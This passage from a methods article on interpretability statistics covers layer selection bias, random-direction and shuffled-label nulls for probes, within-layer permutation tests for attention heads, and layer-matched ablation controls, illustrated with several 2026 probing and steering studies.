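The p-value needs no correction for the number of layers, because the test examples played no part in the search.

Without a separate test set, the best layer's score is biased upward. Suppose all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 0.80, and a researcher scores them on 400 examples, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.02. If the layers' errors are independent, the best layer will score about 0.84 on average. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the best layer will score about 0.81 on average.

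The bias can be small in practice. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the highest accuracy at any of 12 layers with the accuracy at a layer chosen using other examples. The average difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. For steering, *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) chooses a layer using 100 held-out examples. In four settings, the best layer from an exhaustive search did at most 0.3 percentage points better.

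The gain from choosing a layer by its test score was larger for models of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) probed trained and untrained versions of six models on three data sets. Choosing the layer by its test score instead of its validation score raised the result by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of the 36 cases, the layer chosen on the test set beat the output layer, but the one chosen on the validation set did worse than it. These differences aren't purely due to luck on the test set, because a small validation set can also lead to a poor choice of layer. One of the three data sets had only four people in its test set.

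*RAPTOR* selects the layer with the highest validation accuracy separately for each probing method and random seed, taking the lowest layer in a tie. For each of five seeds, the researchers put about 64% of the examples in the training set, 16% in the validation set and 20% in the test set, and gave every method the same split. They then refitted their own probe at the selected layer on the training and validation sets and reported its test accuracy. They also used the validation set to choose the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights. Neither this choice nor the choice of layer biases the test accuracy, because both were made without the test set.

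The test examples need to be new in the way the claim requires. In the main benchmark, statements about the same subject could appear in both the training and test sets. On the CounterFact data set, the new probe beat xRFM, a more elaborate method, by 1.94 percentage points at the chosen layers. When the researchers kept all statements about each subject in the same set, the lead fell to 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.61. That interval may be too narrow, because the five seeds produced different splits of the same statements.

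Since the chosen layer can differ between seeds, the average test accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the layer search, rather than any one layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which repeats the layer choice inside each training set and tests the result on the held-out examples. Over 50 splits, this procedure selected layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times and layer 33 eight times.

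The location of the peak can be even less certain. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) re-examined a claim that the best layer for detecting a model's awareness of being tested shifts with model size. Resampling the items moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst. A claim about where information peaks should therefore include the distribution of best layers across resamples, not just the most common one.

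### Forming a hypothesis on some layers and testing it on others

To hold out layers, a researcher does the following:

1. Divide the layers into an exploratory set and a held-out set before looking at any results.
2. Study the exploratory layers and write down a hypothesis, such as "method A beats method B", and the statistic that will test it.
3. Compute that statistic at the held-out layers.
4. Judge it by how much it varies between examples, for instance with a joint permutation test.

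If the researcher scores the exploratory and held-out layers on the same examples, luck in the choice of examples can carry over from one set of layers to the other. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A happens to lead on average at the exploratory layers. With entirely new data, A would lead again half the time. The table shows how often A would also lead at the held-out layers when they are scored on the same examples, assuming the differences between A and B are jointly normal.

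| Exploratory layers | Held-out layers | Every pair of layers correlated at 0.5 | 0.9 to the power of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Even | 89% | 96% |
| 1–16 | 17–32 | 89% | 62% |
| 1–8 | 25–32 | 85% | 53% |

Splitting odd from even layers is the worst choice, because every held-out layer is nearly a copy of the exploratory layer next to it. A gap of 16 layers nearly solves the problem if the correlation fades with distance, but hardly helps if it stays at 0.5 however far apart the layers are.

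Leaving a gap between explored and held-out layers also excludes most of a model's layers. If each layer of a 32-layer model adds an unrelated update of equal size, layer 16 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with layers 8 and 32, and a higher similarity with every layer between them. A researcher who explored layer 16 and set a limit of 0.71 could use only layers 1 to 8 and layer 32 as held-out layers. A limit of 0.5 would leave only layers 1 to 4. Real layers are usually more similar than this calculation predicts.

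Researchers who work with maps and time series have the same problem and often use blocked or buffered cross-validation. Blocked cross-validation holds out whole regions or periods instead of scattered points. Buffering excludes a strip around the test region from the training data. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) describes a single split with one continuous boundary and a buffer zone excluded from both sides. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) says that researchers with gridded data can drop the blocks that border the test set.

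The buffer has to be wide enough for the dependence to fade. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) notes that many studies set the buffer's width from the variogram, a curve showing how measurements become less alike with distance. The distance at which the curve levels off is a natural width. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) chooses its block size in a similar way, to minimize correlation between training and validation blocks.

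Removing nearby data also shrinks the training set, which can lower accuracy by itself. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) separates the two effects. The study uses buffers of 0 to 30 km around its test areas and, at each distance, runs a control that removes the same number of training parcels at random. If accuracy falls further with the buffer than in the control, the extra drop comes from losing nearby information.

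This method carries over to layers when a researcher fits something across them, such as a regression that predicts steering success from a cheaper measurement. The researcher can fit the regression on layers 1 to 12, leave out layers 13 to 20, test it on layers 21 to 32, and compare the result with one from holding out layers at random. Unlike a forest survey, which can cover more land, a 32-layer model has a fixed number of layers. The layers also share one set of test examples, which survey sites usually don't, so a buffer removes less of the dependence between layers than between sites.

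Held-out layers can show that a pattern extends over depth. If A beats B at layers 5 to 10 and again at layers 25 to 30, A's advantage is not confined to the early layers. If A loses at the later layers, the original finding was too broad. The researcher still needs new examples to show that the result isn't due to the particular prompts, new seeds to show that it survives retraining, and new models to show that it holds in other models.

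A researcher can hold out both layers and examples, for instance by exploring layers 1 to 8 with half the prompts and testing layers 25 to 32 with the other half. If the pattern disappears, testing the second half of the prompts on layers 1 to 8 helps distinguish an unlucky choice of prompts from a real change with depth.

### A layer that was best on the wrong data

Sometimes researchers have labels for one kind of data but want to use the probe on another. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) chooses the layer with the highest average validation AUC over five question-answering data sets, then uses that layer to detect false answers in a sixth. The sixth data set plays no part in the choice, so the search doesn't bias the test. However, the best layer for the first five may be a poor one for the sixth.

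*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports such a case. Some fact-checking systems use a language model to split a passage into separate claims, then check each one. Yen tested whether the model might replace the passage's content with its own stored knowledge by altering a year in biographies of famous people and telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to correct any facts it knew to be wrong. In 62 of 1,449 claims, the model used its stored knowledge to contradict the passage. This almost never happened with a neutral instruction.

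Yen then tested whether the model's activations in these cases resemble those in a more familiar kind of conflict. NQ-Swap is a question-answering data set in which some passages contain a wrong answer that conflicts with the model's memory. Yen trained a probe on NQ-Swap at each layer and applied it, without retraining, to the biography claims at layers 8 to 28. The matched control compares 108 claims that restored the original year with 62 that copied the altered one, all produced under the same instruction.

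The table shows seven of the 21 layers. Its last column is the AUC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed on the matched control.

| Layer | Conflicting vs ordinary claims | Matched control | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
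| 28 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Yen's earlier procedure chose layer 20 because it had the best accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap data. The AUC on the matched control is only 0.63 at that layer, compared with 0.98 at layer 28.

That procedure also leaked data between the training and test sets. Each NQ-Swap example has two nearly identical versions with opposite labels, and the random split often put one in each set. A probe that had learned one version would tend to mislabel the other, so accuracy at layer 8 was 0.24, well below chance. It rose to 0.56 when Yen kept the versions together. Source accuracy is still not a good guide after this fix. On NQ-Swap, it is 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, but layer 20 transfers worse.

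### When random directions do almost as well

The transfer looks convincing on the usual tests. Yen ran a joint permutation test on the best layer, shuffling the claims' labels 2,000 times. No shuffle matched the real result in either comparison, so the p-value is 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. The matched-control AUC is above 0.5 at 16 of 21 layers, so a sign test that treats the layers as independent would also be significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.013.

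But Yen also scored the claims along random directions. At layer 28, the middle 95% of these directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the matched control. The width of this range was between 0.6 and 0.9 at every layer. Most of the probe's AUCs fall inside the range, including the 0.91 at layer 19.

Yen compared the probe with several kinds of null direction and applied Holm's correction for 21 layers. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. Like Bonferroni, it is valid under any dependence between layers.

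| What Yen randomized | Null hypothesis | Result on the matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the claims | The probe's scores are unrelated to the labels | p = 0.0005 for the best layer |
| Labels of the NQ-Swap training data | Training without real conflict labels does as well | Four layers stand out before correction; 100 shuffles are too few to pass it |
| Direction, uniformly | Any direction does as well | Only layer 28 is significant (adjusted p = 0.02) |
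| Direction, following the variance of the NQ-Swap activations | Any direction typical of the training data does as well | Only layer 28 is significant (adjusted p = 0.01) |
| Direction, following the variance of the claims' activations | Any direction typical of the claims does as well | No layer is significant (layer 28: adjusted p = 0.15) |

Before running these comparisons, Yen decided to claim that most layers carry a transferable signal only if the probe beat the null directions in at least half of the layers. Even without correction, the probe beat the uniformly random directions in two layers in the comparison with ordinary claims and in one layer in the matched control. It beat the probes trained on shuffled labels in five layers in the comparison with ordinary claims and in four in the matched control. The claim therefore did not meet Yen's criterion.

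The label test and the direction test disagree because they have different null hypotheses. Shuffling the labels of the 108 and 62 claims gives AUCs centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.046, so an AUC outside roughly 0.41 to 0.59 is significant at a single layer. If the random directions' AUCs are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of them fall outside that range, so most random directions would pass the label test too. Passing it therefore shows that the claims differ along the probe's direction, but not that training on knowledge conflicts found a special direction.

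Noël gives a formula that explains how random directions can separate two groups. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the groups' average activations, $\Sigma$ the covariance within each group, and $d$ the number of coordinates. A random direction captures on average $1/d$ of the squared difference $|\delta|^2$ and $1/d$ of the total variance $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. The $d$ cancels, so if $d'$ is the separation along the direction in standard deviations,

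$$E[d'^2] \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. High dimension alone therefore doesn't prevent random directions from working. The range of 0.09 to 0.91 in Yen's data corresponds to a ratio of about 0.9, which means the groups' averages are about as far apart as the total spread within them. Probes trained directly on the claims are consistent with this, with AUCs of at least 0.98 on the matched control at every layer.

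Cancer researchers have had the same disagreement. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) found that 77% of random gene sets predicted patients' survival at the 5% level. Of 47 published gene sets, 28 did not do significantly better than random sets of the same size. The rate of cell division predicts survival, and it was correlated with the activity of more than half the measured genes, so almost any large set of genes would reflect that rate.

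Random directions don't always do so well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether they can distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations, and finds AUCs close to 0.5 at every layer in six models. The average AUC would be near 0.5 for any data, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely. The evidence that random directions do poorly here is that the AUCs also varied little across the ten random draws. That range depends on the data, so researchers need to measure it for each comparison.

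### Which random directions to use

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes two controls. Refitting with shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect, and using random directions with the same covariance as the activations tests whether any typical direction produces it.

The choice also matters for steering. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The vector was the average difference between paired examples, and it was compared with other directions that had the same side effect on neutral text. It outperformed all 320 uniformly random directions and all 320 drawn from the eight main directions of variation. But 4 of 320 directions made by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging did better than the vector, and the adjusted p-value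 of 0.016 missed the preset threshold of 0.01.

Those four directions had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real steering vector. Flipping signs can leave much of the original direction in place if the pairs mostly differ along it. Luo and colleagues point out that the p-value is still valid if the signs are exchangeable, but the test does not reliably distinguish the vector from directions that closely resemble it. They recommend reporting the cosines along with the p-value.

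In a search over layers, the null directions also need realistic dependence between layers. Noël used random directions that changed gradually with depth, matching the real directions' correlation of 0.89 between adjacent layers. Over longer distances, the random directions lost similarity faster than the real ones, so the search had more separate chances of finding a high score. The real directions scored below this null in six of seven models, but below the shuffled-label null in only three. Matching only the correlation between adjacent layers can therefore make the null too hard to beat.

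### Jagged layer profiles

Layer 28 gave the most promising result in Yen's study, but its interpretation is uncertain. It is the last layer, and the software applies a final normalization there, so its activations are on a different scale from those of other layers. Yen also didn't test whether the probe detects the model's next word instead of a conflict. When Yen regenerated the claims five times, the AUC at layer 28 barely changed, but these runs used the same biographies, and a random direction would also give stable results under that kind of repetition. The obvious follow-up is to test only layer 28 on biographies of other people, which would require no correction for searching across layers because the layer would be chosen in advance.

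The matched-control AUC rises from 0.60 at layer 18 to 0.91 at layer 19, then falls to 0.63 at layer 20. These swings are too large to be noise from the choice of claims, since the 95% interval is 0.86 to 0.95 at layer 19 and 0.53 to 0.72 at layer 20. Over all 21 layers, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.32, compared with the 0.9 used in earlier examples.

Probes trained on the claims succeed at every layer, so the information is available throughout. However, the direction learned from NQ-Swap aligns with it better at some layers than at others. Similar activations at neighbouring layers therefore don't guarantee similar scores for a transferred probe. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, the profiles are smooth enough that choosing a neighbouring layer would hardly matter, but in Yen's study a shift of one layer changes the AUC by about 0.3.

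A jagged profile doesn't make the layers independent observations, however, because all 21 AUCs come from the same claims.

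## Results counted over attention heads

Researchers also count results over attention heads, which far outnumber layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120. With so many apparent observations, even a slight difference can have a tiny p-value. Each head belongs to a layer, so an analyst can shuffle heads within layers or across the whole model, and the two shuffles test different hypotheses.

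### Why heads depend on each other

The heads in a layer all take the same residual stream as input. Each head compares a query vector with a key vector at each position, and the match determines how much of that position's value vector it copies. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but also share the same keys and values. Each group has 7 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

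Bayram, in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, checked whether this sharing inflates a count of retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in the text. Bayram concluded that it does not, because fewer than 4% of the groups with any retrieval head consisted entirely of retrieval heads. However, retrieval heads share groups more often than random placement would predict. Qwen's 58 retrieval heads fall in 27 of its 112 groups, while random placement would spread them over about 47. Llama's 51 fall in 35 groups, where about 47 would be expected. Some of this clustering may occur because retrieval heads are more common in certain layers, not because they share a group.

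Heads with similar functions often cluster by depth. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) identifies 130 heads that respond to repetition, all in layers 16 to 35, and 150 that carry information about concepts, all in layers 22 to 39. Any comparison of these heads with the rest of the model therefore partly compares different depths.

Agreement among the heads of one layer can also be common, even in control layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measures whether heads shift their attention toward a particular passage. At layer 39, 23 of 24 heads do, which would give a one-sided sign test a p-value of 0.0000015. But 21 of 24 heads shift the same way at layer 27 and 20 of 24 at layer 51, both control layers. The paper gives no p-value for layer 39 because it treats the layer as the unit for a claim about a layer, and it measured only four layers.

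### Heads that compensate for each other

Heads can also work against each other. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 small is given a prompt in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands something over, and it has to name the recipient. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name, John, to the output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of head that make a head's importance harder to measure. Negative heads reduce the model's confidence in a token that earlier components predict. Backup heads start imitating another head when researchers ablate it (remove its output or replace it with an average).

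Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Counting the heads that do damage when ablated one at a time would therefore underestimate how much this group matters.

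Some of this opposition is present before any ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually changed the signal from a few important neurons in four models. They wrote $\lambda$ for the signal's strength, which is 1 normally and $-1$ when reversed, and found that the contribution of a later component $r$ approximately follows

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

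Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope $\gamma_r$ and opposed the signal, while 16 had a positive slope and reinforced it. The researchers selected components whose effect on words was easy to read, so the proportions may differ among other components.

A negative slope makes two contributions move in opposite directions when the signal varies between prompts, so they partly cancel in a sum. A test that assumes independence would then be too strict. With 144 heads, even a tiny correlation matters. By the variance formula used earlier for layers, an average correlation of 0.005 between heads multiplies the variance of their sum by 1.7, and one of −0.005 multiplies it by 0.29.

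The compensation found in an ablation experiment does not show whether the average correlation is positive or negative, because two heads may push the output in opposite directions and still both have unusually large effects on the same prompts. The average is also small, which makes it hard to estimate from 10,296 pairs of heads. It is easier to compute the sum or count for each prompt and measure how much it varies across prompts.

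### Shuffling heads within layers

Suppose a researcher has selected some heads, such as retrieval heads, and wants to know whether they score higher than other heads on some measurement. A within-layer permutation test goes as follows:

1. Compute the average score of the selected heads minus the average score of the others.
2. In each layer, shuffle the "selected" labels among that layer's heads, so that the layer keeps the same number of selected heads.
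3. Recompute the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, counting the real labelling as one of the shuffles.

Suppose a model has two layers with four heads each. The heads score 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first layer and 7, 8, 9 and 10 in the second. Four heads are selected, one in the first layer and three in the second. There are $4 \times 4 = 16$ ways to rearrange the "selected" labels within layers, compared with 70 ways to place them among all eight heads. The table shows one-sided p-values for three possible selections.

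| Selected scores | Difference | Difference within layers | p-value, shuffling all heads | p-value, shuffling within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8, 9, 10 | 4.5 | +1.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 and 7, 9, 10 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 7, 8, 9 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The average difference over the 16 within-layer arrangements is 3.0, because three of the four selected heads always come from the layer with higher scores. Subtracting 3.0 from the real difference gives the third column. In the last row, the selected heads are the lowest-scoring in each layer, but their overall average is still higher than that of the other heads.

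A two-sided test also needs this subtraction. In the last row, every arrangement has a difference of at least 1.5, so comparing absolute sizes without subtracting the average also gives a p-value of 1.00. That test would not detect that the selected heads score as low as they can within their layers.

Shuffling within layers assumes that the heads in a layer are interchangeable. If heads that share keys and values also tend to have similar scores or labels, the analyst should shuffle whole groups of these heads rather than individual heads. The test keeps the prompts fixed, so it does not show whether the result would hold on other prompts.

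### Retrieval heads in four models

Bayram used a within-layer test to study how retrieval heads relate to rotary position embeddings, a common way to give a model information about token positions. Each sample was a long text with a random passphrase hidden in it, which the model had to report. A head counted as a retrieval head if, in more than 10% of samples, the position it attended to most was in the passphrase sentence. Each head's score was its "utility", based on the size of the weights that produce its query vectors.

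The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages of retrieval heads and other heads divided by the standard deviation. The last column gives a rank correlation between utility and retrieval score after subtracting each layer's averages.

| Model | Retrieval heads | Cohen's $d$ | Within-layer p-value | Correlation within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
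| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 0.07 | 0.9998 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | −0.49 | 0.0003 | −0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |

LLaMA-2 and OLMo-2 have nearly the same effect size but very different p-values. An ordinary t-test over LLaMA-2's 1,024 heads gave a p-value of 0.000007. Bayram attributes the difference between this value and 0.43 to pseudoreplication and calls the LLaMA-2 effect spurious.

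Another explanation fits the numbers better, which is that LLaMA-2's retrieval heads have high utility because they are in layers where utility is high. If the heads were worth fewer independent observations, chance differences would spread more widely around zero, but shuffling within layers mainly moves the centre of the shuffled differences. With 42 retrieval heads among 1,024, shuffling all heads freely gives $d$ a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the within-layer shuffles were centred on zero, their standard deviation would have to be about 0.6 for a $d$ of 0.47 to have a two-sided p-value of 0.43. They are much more likely to be centred near 0.47, as in the middle row of the toy example. The correlation of only 0.06 within layers also fits this explanation.

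Llama-3.1's p-value is even harder to explain if the shuffled differences are centred on zero. A $d$ of 0.07 would usually give a two-sided p-value of around 0.6, but the reported value is at least 0.9997 for each of three random seeds. Almost every shuffle must therefore have produced a larger difference than the real one. This and the negative correlation within layers suggest that Llama-3.1's retrieval heads have lower utility than other heads in their layers, as in the last row of the toy example. Bayram reports no effect for this model, but subtracting the average shuffled difference could well reveal a significant negative one.

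The strength of the LLaMA-2 evidence therefore depends on the claim. The retrieval heads have higher utility on average, and this difference has no sampling error because utility is computed directly from the weights. There is little evidence that they differ in utility from other heads in the same layer. The claim that retrieval heads tend to occur in high-utility layers has to be tested across 32 layers, which provide only a few independent observations if utility changes smoothly with depth. The t-test exaggerates the evidence for that pattern, as Bayram suspected, but the p-value of 0.43 from shuffling within layers does not show that the pattern is due to chance.

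### Do two tasks use the same heads?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the heads involved in sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, with those involved in factual lying. For each task, Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements and took the top $K$, where $K$ is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two lists of 15 shared 13 heads. Across twelve models, the lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads.

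The hypergeometric test gives the probability of sharing at least $s$ heads if each list is a random selection from all $N$ heads:

$$P(\text{overlap} \ge s) = \sum_{j=s}^{K} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{K-j}}{\binom{N}{K}} .$$

The average overlap under this hypothesis is $K^2/N$, or 1.1 heads for Gemma-2-2B. The expected overlap is larger if important heads cluster at the same depths for both tasks. If the two lists have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, and each layer has $n$ heads, shuffling within layers gives an average overlap of $\sum_\ell a_\ell b_\ell / n$. If both Gemma lists had three heads in each of the same five layers, this would be $5 \times 9/8 \approx 5.6$, about five times the hypergeometric average.

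Pandey therefore ran a layer-stratified test, which shuffles head labels within layers, on eight models. None of the 10,000 shuffles matched the real overlap in any model, so all eight p-values are at their minimum of about 0.0001. This is good evidence that the overlap isn't due only to depth. But because the p-values are all the same, they can't be used to tell which model has the strongest evidence. Pandey also reports the overlap as a multiple of chance, such as 47 times for Qwen2.5-72B, but still uses $K^2/N$ as the chance level. The average overlap across the within-layer shuffles would be a fairer baseline.

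The hypergeometric test can be very misleading, as it is for Gemma-3-27B, which Pandey left out of the main comparison. The model's two lists of 15 top heads shared 8, about 70 times the hypergeometric average. However, the top heads' outputs for the two tasks had an average cosine of only 0.06, so the overlap did not reflect a shared direction. Heads in layer 0 dominated both rankings because their outputs were about 100 times as large as those in other layers. If all 15 heads on each list came from that layer's 32 heads, chance alone would produce an average overlap of 7.0, and an overlap of 8 or more 37% of the time.

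Even a significant stratified test does not show that the shared heads do the same thing in both tasks, because heads with large outputs may rank highly for any task. Pandey addresses this more directly by making comparisons with other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads when the lying task was replaced with a question-answering task that still involved judging correctness, but fell to 5 when that judgement was removed.

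Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, tested a related idea on 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. One score measured how strongly each head attends to matching words in English sentences. Bektursun also attached small trainable input and output layers to the frozen model, trained them on four tasks such as copying bit strings and binary addition, and measured the damage from ablating each head. Four of the most damaging heads were also among the top 38 for word matching. The probability of this under random selection is

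$$\binom{38}{4}\Big/\binom{192}{4} \approx 0.0013 .$$

A fifth head was also among the two most damaging for a task but ranked 114th for word matching. Including it raises the probability to 0.006. Bektursun also shuffled the word-matching scores freely over all 192 heads. The resulting p-values ranged from 0.0013 to 0.013, depending on how many alternative scores and thresholds the test allowed for.

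Three of the four heads are in layer 27, however. Suppose 16 of that layer's 32 heads were in the top 38, along with 8 of the 32 in layer 26, which contains the fourth head. If we keep the number of damaging heads in each layer fixed, the probability that all four are in the top 38 is

$$\frac{\binom{16}{3}}{\binom{32}{3}} \times \frac{8}{32} \approx 0.03,$$

before including the fifth head or allowing for other scores and thresholds. If the top 38 were spread evenly over the six layers, the result would be closer to 0.001. Shuffling within layers would determine which is closer to the truth.

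The free shuffle can support the claim that the two kinds of head overlap more than expected somewhere in these six layers, but it cannot distinguish a link between individual heads from one between layers. Bektursun makes only the broader claim, partly because the pattern did not hold within layer 26. Ablating heads with higher word-matching scores tended to do less damage on a simulated robot task.

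Bektursun also retrained the robot controller with five random seeds. For every seed, ablating the word-matching head in layer 26 did more damage than ablating one particular control head (one-sided p = 0.039). The seeds repeat the comparison between these two heads, but they don't show that word-matching heads matter more in general. When Bektursun ablated each head in the layer for one seed, three other heads did more damage than the word-matching head, which gives a p-value of 4/32, or 0.125.

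### Matched controls for ablation

Comparing selected heads with only one random set is risky, even when the random set comes from the same layers. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) used each of 12 methods to select 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. They compared each selection with at least 20 random sets containing the same number of heads from each layer.

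In one experiment, the selected heads' attention was steered either toward the part of an image with the correct answer or toward a wrong part, and the score was the difference in the correct answer's probability between the two. Random sets of heads scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing against only one random set could have made almost any selection look good or bad. No selection did significantly better than its random sets.

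Kadir and Sonntag got a clear result with the same controls when they stopped heads from attending to the image. For two selections, this reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12 more on relevant images than on irrelevant ones, while the difference for their random sets averaged close to zero. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which would not remain significant after correcting for 12 selections. The researchers therefore drew 250 random sets for these two. None had as large an effect as the real selections, and the corrected p-value was $12/251 \approx 0.048$.

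Exact layer matching can be impossible when the selected heads fill much of a layer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* had to take 103 of the 130 heads in one control set from nearby layers, up to five layers away. A paper should report such shifts, because they bring back some of the difference in depth that matching was meant to remove.

Selecting and testing heads on the same examples biases the result upward, as it does for layers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, avoided this by selecting and testing on separate examples. In each example, GPT-2 small was given four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads whose ablation most reduced the log-probability of the right word, then measured their effect on another 100.

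Three of the five heads were in layer 0, one was in layer 1 and one was in layer 11. For the layer-matched control, each set contained three of the nine other heads in layer 0 and one of the 11 others in each of layers 1 and 11. Huang drew 1,000 of the 10,164 possible sets. For a second control, Huang drew 1,000 sets of five from all 144 heads.

| Heads | Average effect on held-out examples | Range |
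|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval over examples) |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Random, any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |

No random set had as large an effect as the selected heads, so both p-values are 0.001, the minimum with 1,000 draws. The layer-matched comparison supports the claim that these heads matter more for this task than other heads in the same layers, and the held-out examples show that the effect isn't a result of how Huang chose the heads.

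The design also depends on ablating individual heads correctly. A common shortcut sets part of the attention block's output to zero after the block has already mixed the heads together. Huang compared this shortcut with proper ablation and found that the effects of the 144 heads under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, with no heads in common between the two top-five lists.

The selected heads might still be important for many tasks besides copying. To test this, Huang subtracted their effect on simple addition problems from their effect on copying. The difference was larger than for random sets from any layer, but not significantly so (p = 0.078). In a planned repetition with 500 examples, the difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.056, and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference was significant (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports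 an effect of these heads on copying, but doesn't show that the effect is specific to copying.
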